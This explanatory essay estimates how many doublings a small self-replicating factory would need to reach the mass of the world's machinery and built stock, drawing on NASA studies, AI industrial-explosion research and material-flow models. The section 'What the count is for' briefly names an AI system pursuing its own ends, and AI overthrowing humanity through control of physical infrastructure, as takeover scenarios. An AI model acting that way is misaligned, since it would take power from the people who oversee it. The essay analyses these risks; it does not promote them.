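# How many doublings would take a small self-replicating factory to the mass of the world's industry

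## The calculation and where it comes from

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that can make more machines of the same kinds, so the factory grows by its own output. Engineers have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly for use on the Moon and in space. More recently, researchers who study advanced AI have considered it for industry on Earth. A short calculation gives the number of times such a factory would have to double in mass to weigh as much as all the world's machinery and plant.

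A 100-tonne self-replicating factory would need about 27 doublings to reach the mass of the world's industry, taken here as about 13 gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) of machinery and plant. That is 130 million times the factory's mass, and 27 doublings multiply a mass by 134 million. The growth would take 27 days at one doubling a day, or 27 years at one doubling a year.

### The formula

Write m for the starting mass and M for the target mass. Each doubling multiplies the mass by 2, so after n doublings the factory weighs m × 2ⁿ. Setting this equal to M and solving for n gives

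n = log₂(M/m)

and, if every doubling takes the same time T,

total time = n × T.

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times one has to double 1 to reach it. Here M/m is 1.3 × 10⁸, and its base-2 logarithm is 26.95.

A constant doubling time means exponential growth, because the mass added in any period is proportional to the mass already there. If each tonne of machinery takes the same time to make another tonne of machinery, 100 tonnes take as long to become 200 as 100 million tonnes take to become 200 million. In continuous form, a starting mass m grows to m × e^(gt) after time t, where g is the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g. Economists usually quote g, and a rate of 0.59 per year means a doubling time of 1.2 years. By contrast, an ordinary factory that made 100 tonnes of goods a year, none of them machines that make more machines, would need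 130 million years to produce 13 Gt.

After 20 of the 27 doublings the factory weighs about 105 million tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the target, and the last doubling adds half of the final mass. A tenfold error in either the starting mass or the target mass changes the count by only 3.3 doublings, whereas a tenfold error in the doubling time makes the whole schedule wrong by a factor of ten.

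### Seed, system, closure and stock

The *seed factory* is the initial set of machines, here 1 to 100 tonnes, that can produce more machines of the same kinds. The *replicating system* is the seed together with everything it has produced that is still producing machines. It excludes worn-out machines and any goods the factory sells, so the doubling time refers only to the mass still at work.

*Closure* is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a replicating system makes for itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, also includes control, so a factory that needs people or distant computers to direct it lacks closure in information. Full closure is a demanding standard. The definition in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar machines, requires the factory to make every component of itself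 and every tool that makes those components.

"Self-replicating" means very little without some measure of closure. The NASA team imagined a row of finished industrial robots, each lacking only a fuse. When the first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, it has, in a sense, reproduced. To get from there to something useful, the team proposed a series of demonstrations in which a robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, later make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore and soil.

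Industry has already reached the lowest levels of self-replication. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a plant of the Japanese robot maker Fanuc where a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots and other robots assemble the larger models. They call these robots effectively self-replicating, "given parts", but making the parts is most of the difficulty. Studies of space manufacturing from around 1980 put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent, though for production lines that did not have to copy themselves. The remainder, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would include microelectronics and ball bearings. Importing 4 per cent of the mass would mean 4 tonnes for a 100-tonne seed, but about half a billion tonnes for 13 Gt of industry.

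*In-use stock* is the mass of materials in objects still in service, such as the copper wiring in a house. It excludes waste, such as a broken kettle at the tip. The comparison needs a stock because the seed's mass is also a stock. The world's yearly steel output is a flow, so dividing it by the seed's mass would answer a different question.

### From von Neumann's automaton to the lunar factory

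Sceptics once doubted that a machine could copy itself. They pointed out that cars cannot build the assembly line that makes them, so perhaps machines can build only things simpler than themselves. They also saw an infinite regress, because a machine that builds from a description of itself must contain that description, so the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on.

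The mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem of self-replication after his work on early electronic computers. His "kinematic" machine is surrounded by spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until a second machine is complete. Then it copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on. Copying the tape avoids an infinite regress in which the tape would have to contain a description of itself. The machine first reads the tape as instructions for building, then duplicates it without interpreting it, so the tape only has to describe the machine.

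Von Neumann only sketched the kinematic machine informally. His formal demonstration used a grid of simple cells, each in one of 29 possible states, in which a pattern can compute, construct and reproduce itself. This settled the logic of self-reproduction but left the engineering almost untouched, since the kinematic machine doesn't make its own parts, which are already sophisticated. Konrad Zuse, who built the first programmable digital computer in 1941, approached the problem through manufacturing. In remarks that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he proposed a tool factory that could reproduce its own essential components, and recalled that the idea met with complete opposition.

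In 1980, the team at NASA's summer study at the University of Santa Clara sketched a lunar factory that would land as a 100-ton seed and build more of itself out of lunar soil. They assumed that it could make 100 tons of its own components in a year, but called this replication time a "strawman" and the design a proof of principle. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the growth law as T = 1 + log₂N, where N is the number of seed-equivalents after T years and the 1 is a year of setting up. This is the formula above with a doubling time of one year.

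According to both publications, the factory's output could exceed 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, roughly the world's industrial output at the time of the study. Simple doubling gives only 13 million tons a year by then. The larger figure assumes that all the machines cooperate on one copy at a time, so that a factory N times its original mass finishes the next copy in 1/N of a year, and that each copy starts work at once. Building N copies then takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years, which for large N grows like the natural logarithm of N and gives one doubling every 8.3 months. So a factory that makes its own mass in a year can double every twelve months or roughly every eight, depending on how soon new machines start work, and over 27 doublings the difference is more than eight years.

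The table in the NASA report lists the 18 years as "working years" alongside 36 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the lunar night. For that date, it gives 3.7 billion tons, slightly less than the figure in the text.

Freitas and Gilbreath also conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. The 100-ton figure came partly from what NASA could expect to land on the Moon, so a seed of that size may be too small to contain everything it needs.

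### Why the question now concerns AI

The world's industry already replicates itself, in that its factories together make all the machines they use. But every stage needs workers, whom factories can't make. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) bases its argument on this limit. Extra factories are useless without workers to run them, so the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the reinvested fifth goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

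If AI could do any job a person can do remotely, which is roughly what Binder means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), it could also operate machinery. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them today, so Binder thinks physical automation has been limited by control rather than hardware. Workers could then be manufactured from chips and actuators. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee pays for itself in six weeks. Once industry can build its own workforce, it can use its output to expand capacity, and growth compounds.

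Using US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, Binder finds that a fully automated economy with American production methods of 2017 would double its output about once a year. His method descends from von Neumann's 1945 work on the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything, so the longer version of the calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, calls the result the "Von Neumann growth rate".

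Davidson and Hadshar had reached a similar starting figure by rougher means in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note whose methods and conclusions they hold with limited confidence. In their account, a whole array of factories replicates together by making parts for machines that make parts for further machines, and no single robot copies itself. They think doublings might eventually take days or weeks.

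All of this depends on AI that does not yet exist, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to AGI. Some economists also doubt that automation would produce explosive growth even as AI improves. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft that applies a task-based model to US sectors, argue that "weak links" would restrain that growth, because output depends on many tasks together and the ones machines do badly hold back the rest. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers. That seems right for a whole economy, but it helps a small actor much less, because matching the world's industry would still take roughly a twentieth of the world's industrial workforce.

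Applying a one-year doubling time to a seed factory is also an extrapolation, because Binder's tables describe 402 industries at full size. His growth rate carries over to 100 tonnes of machinery only if one can shrink every steel mill and chip plant in proportion, and the NASA team found that many of their subsystems were already nearing the size below which proportional scaling fails. The seed's doubling time could be longer than a year because small plants lose economies of scale, or shorter because, as Davidson and Hadshar note, small machines are quicker to build.

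### What the count is for

People who make this calculation usually want to know whether, and how soon, a small actor with a seed factory could match the world's industry. The actor might be a company, a small state or an AI system pursuing its own ends. If only 27 doublings separate 100 tonnes from 13 Gt, an actor could build a large industrial base without starting with one. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give a leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage. They add that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster doubling would bring the danger sooner. Binder stresses that a state with few people but an autonomous industrial base could produce more weapons than a far more populous one, and that a two-year head start means four times the production in an economy that doubles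 yearly.

The argument is persuasive partly because the starting size matters so little. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* works through a version in money, in which investors build an autonomous sector that reinvests all its output. If they invest 13 per cent of US GDP each year, the sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years. If they invest 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only about seven years, because it requires about seven more doublings at one a year.

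But the formula assumes that the mass of the world's industry stays fixed. If the rest of the world's industry doubles every T_w years, the seed catches up only at the difference between the two rates, and the time becomes n / (1/T − 1/T_w). With a seed that doubles yearly and a world that doubles every 25 years, the 27 years become 28. If the rest of the world owns the same machines and doubles just as fast, the seed never catches up. Binder expects the technology to be hard to contain, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its owner very rich. That makes it easier for a small actor to start, but also more likely that larger ones will. A rival who began with 10,000 tonnes would need six or seven fewer doublings.

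## The mass of everything people have built and still use

The broadest target for a seed factory is everything people have built and still use, including buildings and roads. Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues (2024) estimate in *From extraction to end-uses and waste management* that all this weighed 1,093 Gt in 2016. Buildings, roads and other civil engineering made up 1,080 Gt. The remaining 13 Gt, the target in the opening calculation, was machinery, vehicles and short-lived products.

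All estimates of the mass of everything people have built and still use come from models, because it can't be weighed directly. Recent estimates range from about 660 to 1,150 Gt, mostly because some studies count concrete that others leave out.

### How a material-flow study weighs the world

A material-flow study counts the tonnes of material an economy extracts, builds into goods and discards. Because mass is conserved, whatever enters an economy either stays there or leaves as exports, emissions or waste. If researchers knew how much steel, cement and gravel had gone into use each year, and how much had come out as scrap and rubble, they could add up the yearly differences to find the stock still in use.

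Production and trade are fairly well recorded, but most demolition isn't, so modellers calculate the scrap and rubble from how long they expect things to last. Müller, Hilty and Widmer (2014), in *Modeling Metal Stocks and Flows*, reviewed 60 studies of metals and found that they share a basic principle. They calculate what leaves the stock from what went in, or from the size of the stock, together with an assumed distribution of lifetimes.

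The calculation usually uses a cohort model, which treats everything that entered use in one year as a group that ages together. Demographers can estimate a population in much the same way from birth records and survival tables.

Estimating this mass starts with the tonnage of each material that went into use each year. *Compilation of an economy-wide material flow database for 14 stock-building materials* (Plank, Streeck and colleagues, 2022) gives these figures for newly extracted material in 177 countries from 1900 to 2016, following each material from extraction through raw and semi-finished products to manufacture.

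The modeller then divides each year's tonnage among uses, because steel in a bridge lasts longer than steel in a washing machine. Wiedenhofer and colleagues' model, MISO2 (the second version of "Material Inputs, Stocks and Outputs"), divides 20 materials among 13 uses.

Each use has a lifetime curve, which gives the share of a cohort still in service at each age. Modellers often assume that lifetimes are normally distributed. If bridges last 75 years on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years, then 84 per cent of a cohort is still standing at 60, half at 75 and 16 per cent at 90.

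The stock in any year is the sum of the survivors:

S(t) = Σ I(y) × s(t − y)

Here I(y) is the tonnage that entered use in year y, s(t − y) is the share of it that survives to year t, and the sum runs over every year up to t. The modeller repeats this for each material and each use and adds the results. The survival curve s also gives each year's waste, the mass that goes out of use between one year and the next. Any waste that people recycle into new products counts as a new addition.

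The global series starts in 1900 with a stock of about 35 Gt, to account for what people had already built. This figure comes from estimated flows since 1820 and assumes that nothing existed before then. That assumption is false, but the mass it leaves out is tiny compared with what people added later.

### A worked example

An invented country makes steel in only four years: 100 tonnes in 1960, 200 in 1980, 400 in 2000 and 800 in 2020. Half of each batch goes into buildings and half into machines. Half of the buildings last at least 60 years, and half of the machines last at least 20 years. The stock at the end of 2020 is:

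| Year | Steel made (t) | Into buildings (t) | Share surviving | Building steel left (t) | Into machines (t) | Share surviving | Machine steel left (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| 1980 | 200 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2000 | 400 | 200 | 100% | 200 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 2020 | 800 | 400 | 100% | 400 | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,500 | 750 | | 705 | 750 | | 510 |

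The country has made 1,500 tonnes of steel and still uses 1,215. The other 285 tonnes became scrap.

Suppose the modeller has overestimated how long buildings last, and half of them last only 40 years. Survival falls to 90 per cent for the 2000 batch, 50 per cent for 1980 and 10 per cent for 1960. Building steel drops from 705 to 635 tonnes, and the whole stock drops by only 6 per cent, although the typical building's life is a third shorter. The effect is small because production in this country doubles every 20 years, so most of the steel is too young to have worn out under either assumption.

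If additions to the stock double every 20 years and every object lasts exactly L years, the stock is proportional to 1 − 2^(−L/20). This factor is 0.75 for a life of 40 years and 0.875 for a life of 60 years, so the longer life adds about 17 per cent to the stock. If additions stayed constant, it would add 50 per cent.

Errors in production, by contrast, carry through to the stock in full. If the mills made 20 per cent more steel every year than they reported, the stock is 20 per cent larger. So for the world as a whole, the quality of the tonnage records should matter more than the accuracy of the lifetimes.

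### The main totals

Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the mass of everything people have built and still use grew 23-fold between 1900 and 2010, to about 800 Gt, or roughly 115 tonnes per person.

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, extrapolated a later version of the Vienna data, which ran to 2015. They put human-made mass at about 1,100 Gt in 2020, roughly the dry weight of all living things on Earth. They estimate that the two became equal in 2020, plus or minus six years. Most of that margin probably comes from the biomass estimate, which has an uncertainty of 16 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for human-made mass. Including the water in living things doubles biomass to about 2,200 Gt and moves the date to around 2037.

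Their definition covers solid, inanimate objects that people have made and still use. It leaves out people, livestock, crops, rock that miners move without using, and the water bound in concrete. It counts abandoned buildings as waste. The materials they include make up more than 98 per cent of the mass that enters the stock.

Elhacham and colleagues also found that people were adding about 30 Gt a year, or more than the body weight of every person each week, and that the stock was doubling roughly every 20 years. According to *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, a study that maps the mass of built structures in the United States, this growth has tracked the world's inflation-adjusted GDP almost exactly. The stock grew from 35 Gt in 1900 to 1,100 Gt in 2020, which is about five doublings at an average of 24 years each.

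MISO2 also breaks the stock down by use. Of the 1,093 Gt in 2016, roads accounted for 313 Gt, residential buildings 290 Gt, civil engineering other than roads 243 Gt, and non-residential buildings 234 Gt. Nine other uses made up the remaining 13 Gt, or 1.2 per cent of the total.

Most of the stock is stone in one form or another. The extrapolated figures for 2020 are 549 Gt of concrete, 386 Gt of loose aggregates (the sand and gravel under roads and buildings), 91 Gt of bricks and 65 Gt of asphalt. Iron and steel come to 35 Gt, about 3 per cent of the total, and copper to half a gigatonne.

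Elhacham and colleagues' figure of 1,100 Gt is for 2020 and MISO2's 1,093 Gt is for 2016, so they agree less closely than they seem to. The unrounded 2020 figure is 1,154 Gt. Subtracting growth of 30 Gt a year gives about 1,030 Gt for 2016, which makes MISO2 roughly 6 per cent higher. The estimates are still close, but that is weak evidence that either is right, because they use the same general method, and Krausmann and Wiedenhofer worked on both MISO2 and the dataset that Elhacham and colleagues used.

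### Why the estimates differ

Modellers usually measure uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with different inputs. Wiedenhofer, describing the original MISO model, applied a range of possible values to the material data and to every parameter, then looked at how far the resulting stocks spread. Margins such as the 6 per cent above come from work of this kind. The method is a fair measure of how much known errors in the inputs affect the result, but it doesn't measure the effect of a choice that every run shares, such as leaving out a class of structure.

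Estimates vary much more between models than within a single model. *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* (Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 studies by dividing the highest estimate of each stock by the lowest. Within a single model, the typical ratio for the world stock of one material was 1.2, ranging from 1.1 for cement to 1.5 for aluminium. Between models, the typical ratio for one kind of use, such as roads or housing, was 2.1 worldwide. The ratio was 1.6 for roads and 7 for non-residential buildings. For copper in non-residential buildings, the highest estimate was 100 times the lowest.

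Those ratios apply to parts of the stock, and some of the errors should cancel in the total. Still, the review found that only seven of fifteen global studies reported any uncertainty range for their historical stocks. Several members of the MISO2 team co-wrote the review, so its criticism is hardly hostile.

The production records are weakest for sand and gravel, which Wiedenhofer and colleagues identify as an area of low data quality. One can estimate the quantity from cement instead. A tonne of cement needs about six to seven tonnes of sand and gravel, according to a US Geological Survey figure that the mining consultancy SRK repeats in *Sand and aggregate diminishing natural resources and potential sources*. Choosing seven rather than six raises both the estimate and the resulting stock by 17 per cent. Concrete and loose aggregates together weigh about 935 Gt, so an error of 10 per cent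 in them is more than 90 Gt, or seven times the weight of all the machinery, vehicles and short-lived products in MISO2.

Building lifetimes are hard to measure because most of the world's buildings are still standing. If most of the houses built in a given decade still stand, their average lifetime isn't yet known. The problem is worst for the newest buildings, which make up most of the mass.

The lifetime of a road is hard to define. The literature typically uses ten years, but van Engelenburg, Berrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Material circularity strategies in the stock-flow-service nexus* that resurfacing usually replaces only the top 20 per cent of the material and leaves the gravel beneath in place. With their correction, a 1,000-tonne road needs 20 tonnes of new material a year instead of 100. A cohort model that applied the ten-year lifetime to the whole road would leave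 out gravel that is still there, so its estimate of the stock would be far too low.

Studies also differ in what they count. Streeck and colleagues cite two road studies in which 20 per cent of the difference between the results comes from whether the studies included ancillary facilities, such as ventilation systems. Even when studies count the same things, the measurements can be poor. Official statistics and remote sensing give estimates of floor area in the United States that differ by a factor of three, and one group found 38 per cent more concrete in the substructures of bridges than the drawings showed. Estimates disagree most for low-income countries, where researchers have the least data.

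### Why one estimate is only 81 tonnes per person

Van Engelenburg and colleagues find that 81 tonnes of material per person support the world's services, which implies about 660 Gt for a population of 8.1 billion. That is about two-fifths less than the total from MISO2, an older estimate that works out at 145 tonnes per person in 2016. The gap must come mostly from differences between the estimates, because the world has not demolished two-fifths of its buildings and roads since 2016.

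MISO2 works top-down, starting from everything that producers made and subtracting what has worn out. Van Engelenburg and colleagues work bottom-up. They count objects, or estimate the number that people need, and multiply by the typical mass of each material in one object. Their inventory includes only homes, offices, shops, hotels, schools, hospitals, roads, railways, power systems, vehicles, machinery, furniture and appliances. They say that it leaves out concrete in industrial, infrastructural and military uses, and perhaps some aggregates.

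Civil engineering other than roads explains about half of the 64-tonne gap. It accounts for 32 tonnes per person in MISO2, and the inventory includes little of it. Most of the rest of the gap is in buildings and roads, which come to about 111 tonnes per person in MISO2, while buildings and transport infrastructure together come to 79 tonnes in the inventory. The inventory's list of non-residential buildings omits factories and warehouses, which must account for part of this 32-tonne difference. The remainder may come from missing aggregates or lower figures for the mass of a square metre of floor or road.

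An earlier inventory shows more exactly where the missing mass lies. *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass* (Matitia, 2022), a master's thesis at McGill University, estimated the mass of 23 classes of object in 2020, from passenger cars to pipelines. Together they weighed 699 Gt, about 90 tonnes per person, or two-thirds of the top-down total for the same materials. For railways, Matitia collected the length of track in each country, adjusted it for double track, and multiplied by 117.7 tonnes of steel per kilometre. The estimate omits sleepers and the gravel bed for lack of data, a small example of how inventories underestimate mass.

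Matitia's results are compared with MISO2 below. The categories match only roughly, some inventory figures come from rounded percentages, and the inventory excludes bricks.

| Use | Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2016 (Gt) | Matitia, 2020 (Gt) |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 313 | 377 |
| Residential buildings | 290 | 246 |
| Non-residential buildings | 234 | about 50, services only |
| Other civil engineering | 243 | about 15 |
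| Everything else | 13 | about 15 |
| Total | 1,093 | 699 |

The inventory has more mass in roads than MISO2 does and nearly as much in housing. Almost all of the shortfall is in non-residential buildings and civil engineering, and most of it is concrete (291 Gt). Matitia suggests that this concrete is in poorly documented structures such as industrial buildings, storage facilities, ports, bridges and tunnels. Streeck and colleagues also note that few researchers have studied civil engineering or machinery at a global scale.

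The concrete missing from the inventories probably exists. Concrete is made with cement, the material on which the studies in Streeck and colleagues' review agree best. If producers made that much cement, most of the concrete must still be standing somewhere, and an inventory without factories, dams or harbours would probably miss it. The top-down total is therefore the better estimate of the total mass, though the inventories better show what it consists of. The inventories aren't simply lower limits, however. Matitia's aluminium stock is about 60 per cent larger than the top-down figure, possibly because the assumed aluminium content of a house comes mostly from studies of rich countries.

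The stock is also spread unevenly. Another bottom-up study, which van Engelenburg and colleagues cite, puts the world average at 88 tonnes per person, with 19 tonnes in Africa and 193 in Western Europe. In Matitia's count, China holds 24 per cent of the mass, the United States 13 per cent and India 7 per cent. A seed factory that only had to match China's share would need about two fewer doublings.

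### The stock today

The MISO2 series ends in 2016, and Elhacham and colleagues extrapolated their 2020 figure from data that end in 2015. Van Engelenburg and colleagues use data from 2020 to 2024, but their narrower scope makes their total a poor substitute. Some of their categories appear to fall around 2020, but they attribute this to low values in the datasets that run past 2019, so it isn't evidence that the stock shrank.

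A figure for 2026 therefore has to be a projection. The last total based on production data is 1,093 Gt, for 2016, and adding 30 Gt a year gives about 1,390 Gt. Streeck and colleagues report that the stock in the Vienna model grew by 20 per cent between 2011 and 2016, and two more five-year periods at that rate would give about 1,570 Gt. The best present estimate is around 1,500 Gt, uncertain by at least 100 Gt either way, and lower if construction has slowed since 2016. Using 1,500 Gt instead of 1,093 Gt would add less than half a doubling to the number the seed needs.

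## The mass of machinery and plant

Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of the mass that people have built and still use. It weighs between 4 and 13 Gt, probably about 6 or 7 Gt. Industrial buildings and the power stations that supply industry weigh several times as much, but their mass is far less certain.

Machinery here means the equipment that businesses and governments use to produce and move things, such as looms and lorries. Plant means the fixed structures around it, such as factory buildings, power stations and electricity grids. Matching the world's capacity to make things doesn't require matching its houses, so machinery and plant are usually better targets than the whole stock.

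### The 13 Gt figure

Wiedenhofer and colleagues' figure of 13 Gt for machinery, vehicles and short-lived products excludes factory buildings, which their model, MISO2, counts with other non-residential buildings.

This total is also an upper bound on the mass of machinery and plant, because it includes short-lived products, which don't make anything, and household goods such as family cars and refrigerators.

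How much of it is industrial equipment? Galbraith, Faisal and colleagues (2024), in *Delineating the Technosphere*, divided everything people have built according to its purpose. They combined MISO2 with Matitia's inventory and several other sources, and put all movable objects at about 17 Gt. Their rounded figures, grouped here, add up to slightly less:

| Movable objects | Mass (Gt) |
|---|---|
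| Equipment for making goods | 2 |
| Construction machinery | 2 |
| Equipment for processing materials | 0.8 |
| Energy equipment | 0.7 |
| Farming and fishing equipment | 0.6 |
| Mining equipment | 0.4 |
| Food-processing equipment | 0.4 |
| Road and rail vehicles | 3 |
| Storage and logistics equipment | 1 |
| Ships | 0.6 |
| Furniture, clothing, computers, household goods and the rest | about 4 |

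The first seven rows, the equipment that extracts, processes and makes things, add up to 6.9 Gt, a little over two-fifths of the total. The same share of MISO2's 13 Gt would be about 5.5 Gt.

These figures are rough. Galbraith and colleagues give each category an uncertainty factor, which is three or five for most industrial equipment. With a factor of three, a mass of 2 Gt could be anything from 0.7 to 6 Gt. The table is not an independent check on MISO2, because much of its content comes from MISO2 and Wiedenhofer and Matitia worked on both.

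### Working back from what firms spend on machines

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a more independent estimate in *Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital*. They calculated how much metal was required by the annual spending of firms and governments on new machinery in 49 countries and regions. They found that the machinery in service in 2019 had taken 7.3 Gt of metal to make, compared with 3.3 Gt for the machinery in service in 2000.

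To get from spending to metal, they used input-output tables, as Binder did for his growth rate. A firm that buys a lathe causes the lathe maker to buy castings and motors. The foundry then buys iron, the motor maker buys copper wire, and so on back to the mine. The calculation adds up all these rounds of purchases at once:

F = s (I − A)⁻¹ K

The metal footprint of one year's new machines is F = s(I − A)⁻¹K, where K is that year's spending on new machinery, A is the matrix of purchases each industry makes per unit of its own output, and s is the metal each industry uses per unit of output. The term (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, where I accounts for the machinery itself, A for what its makers buy, A² for what their suppliers buy, and so on.

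Jiang and colleagues then fed each year's footprint into a cohort model, with survival curves that vary by type of machine and by the industry using it. Most machinery lasts between 10 and 30 years, so they needed figures from well before 2000. Their tables begin in 1995, and for 1970 to 1994 they assumed that industries bought from one another in the same proportions as in 1995 to 1997. This assumption has little effect on the 2019 estimate, because few machines from before 1995 were still in use. A more important weakness is that the tables for years after 2015 are projections.

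The machinery is spread unevenly across countries. In 2019, China's machinery accounted for 2.3 Gt of the footprint, the United States' for 1.1 Gt and Japan's for 0.6 Gt, followed by India's with 0.3 Gt and South Korea's and Germany's with 0.2 Gt each. In 2000, China's footprint was only 37 per cent of the United States'. Per person, the United States still had twice as much as China in 2019 (3.4 tonnes against 1.7), and Switzerland had the most, at 5 tonnes.

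### Why 7.3 Gt overstates the metal in the machines

The metal footprint includes metal that never ends up in a machine. If a factory cut away 2 tonnes of metal as shavings to make a 10-tonne lathe, and its suppliers used up another tonne in cutting tools, spare parts and steel drums, the lathe's footprint would be 13 tonnes. Jiang and colleagues had no reliable data on these losses, so they made no correction, and they warn that their figure may overstate the stock.

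The size of the error also differs between countries. A machine made through a wasteful supply chain has a larger footprint than an identical machine made through an efficient one, so some of the gap between China and the United States might reflect how efficiently their factories work rather than how much machinery they have.

The metal data have the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues describe them as the usable metal that miners extract from ore. By that description, a machine made from recycled steel adds little to the footprint, however heavy it is.

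The figure also leaves out the non-metal parts of machines, which is a small omission for heavy equipment. Matitia cites a study of an 18-tonne off-road machine that was 89 per cent iron and steel, 7 per cent rubber and about 1.5 per cent plastic and glass. Office equipment and furniture, which the footprint also covers, would contain a much larger share of plastic and wood.

Jiang and colleagues' figure for all materials, 91.8 Gt, includes the whole weight of the mined ore and the other raw materials used along the supply chain, so it is not the mass of the machines. For each tonne of metal in the footprint, people extracted nearly 13 tonnes of material.

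The 7.3 Gt estimate follows national accounting rules, so it counts products only when someone buys them as fixed capital. It covers eight groups of products, including general machinery, electrical equipment, computers, medical instruments, motor vehicles, other transport equipment and furniture. Aguilar Hernandez (2021), in *A macro level of assessment of material circularity*, explains that the rules exclude household durables and small tools such as saws and hammers, even though many of them last for years. The estimate therefore includes a haulier's lorry and a hotel's washing machine, but not a family's car or washing machine. This is close to the right boundary for a comparison with a seed factory.

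### What steel statistics imply

Most machinery is steel, so the world's steel stock can be used as another check. Matitia started from a stock of 35.4 Gt of iron and steel in 2020 and assumed that 15 to 16 per cent of it was in mechanical equipment, a category that ranges from bulldozers and rolling mills to hand tools. This gives about 5.5 Gt.

That is probably too high. The percentage comes from the World Steel Association, whose breakdown appears to describe where each year's new steel goes. Machines wear out sooner than buildings, so their share of the steel still in use must be smaller than their share of new steel.

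The factor from the previous section, 1 − 2^(−L/20) for objects that last L years, can correct for this. If machines last 20 years, the factor is 0.5. If everything else made of steel lasts 50 years on average, its factor is 0.82. Sixteen per cent of new steel then becomes

0.16 × 0.5 / (0.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.82) ≈ 10 per cent

of the steel in use, or about 3.7 Gt.

Aluminium points to the same answer. Matitia estimated the aluminium in machinery in two ways and averaged the results. The first, based on 5.5 Gt of steel and the composition of the off-road machine, gives 72 million tonnes. The second, based on the 9 per cent of aluminium production that goes into mechanical equipment and an assumed machine life of 12 years, gives 49 million tonnes, about a third less. If the lower figure is right and the composition holds, the steel should also be a third lower, which again gives about 3.7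 Gt. The close agreement is partly luck, because one type of off-road machine can hardly represent all the world's machinery.

The yearly flow of steel gives a similar result. Aguilar Hernandez found that people added about 30 Gt of materials to the stock in 2011, of which 5.2 per cent, or 1.56 Gt, was steel. If 16 per cent of the steel went into mechanical equipment, that was 0.25 Gt. At that rate, 15 to 20 years of additions come to 3.7 to 5 Gt.

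All these estimates of mechanical equipment include bulldozers and cranes but exclude lorries and ships. If the machines are 89 per cent steel by mass, 3.7 Gt of steel implies about 4.2 Gt of machines, and 5.5 Gt implies about 6.2 Gt.

### Counting vehicles, machine tools and robots

A bottom-up count works best for vehicles, because governments register them. Matitia assumed that a small or medium-sized car weighs 1.35 tonnes, that a large one weighs 2 tonnes, and that 30 per cent of cars are large, which gives an average of 1.55 tonnes. For commercial vehicles, Matitia assumed 1.8 tonnes for a van, 7.4 tonnes for a heavy vehicle and 5.7 tonnes for a trailer. Fewer than one in five commercial vehicles is heavy, so the average is only 3.2 tonnes, including a share of the trailers.

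A fleet of a billion cars and 350 million commercial vehicles, about the size of the world's in the mid-2010s, would therefore weigh 2.7 Gt. This agrees with the 3 Gt for road and rail vehicles in the table above, although that figure partly comes from the same inventory. Commercial vehicles account for about 1.1 Gt and cars for nearly 1.6 Gt, so private cars are probably a tenth or more of MISO2's 13 Gt.

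Adding 1.1 Gt of commercial vehicles and 0.6 Gt of ships to 4.2 Gt of mechanical equipment gives 5.9 Gt. Using 6.2 Gt for the equipment gives 7.9 Gt. The 7.3 Gt metal footprint lies between these sums, even though it should overstate the mass. But the lower sum adds nothing for computers, transformers or office furniture, which the footprint covers. A true figure of 6 or 7 Gt for 2019 would fit the evidence reasonably well.

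Estimates for other machines are much less reliable, often because the typical mass is wrong. Matitia gives the average four-wheel tractor a mass of 12 tonnes, based on the catalogues of two large American manufacturers, but most of the world's farmers use much smaller ones. The inventory lists a railway wagon at 80 tonnes, which looks like the weight of a loaded one. Even with these heavy tractors, it puts agricultural machinery at only 0.2 per cent of the world's steel, or about 0.07 Gt. Galbraith and colleagues estimate 0.6 Gt for all farming and fishing equipment. Some of that eightfold gap comes from the wider category, and the rest from how little anyone knows about the mass of particular types of machine.

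Industrial robots weigh very little by comparison. At half a tonne each, ten million of them, more than the world's factories now use, would weigh 5 million tonnes, or 0.005 Gt.

Machine tools (the lathes, mills, presses and grinders that shape metal parts) weigh more. If the world has 20 million of them averaging 5 tonnes each, they total 0.1 Gt. The count and the average weight are both guesses, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

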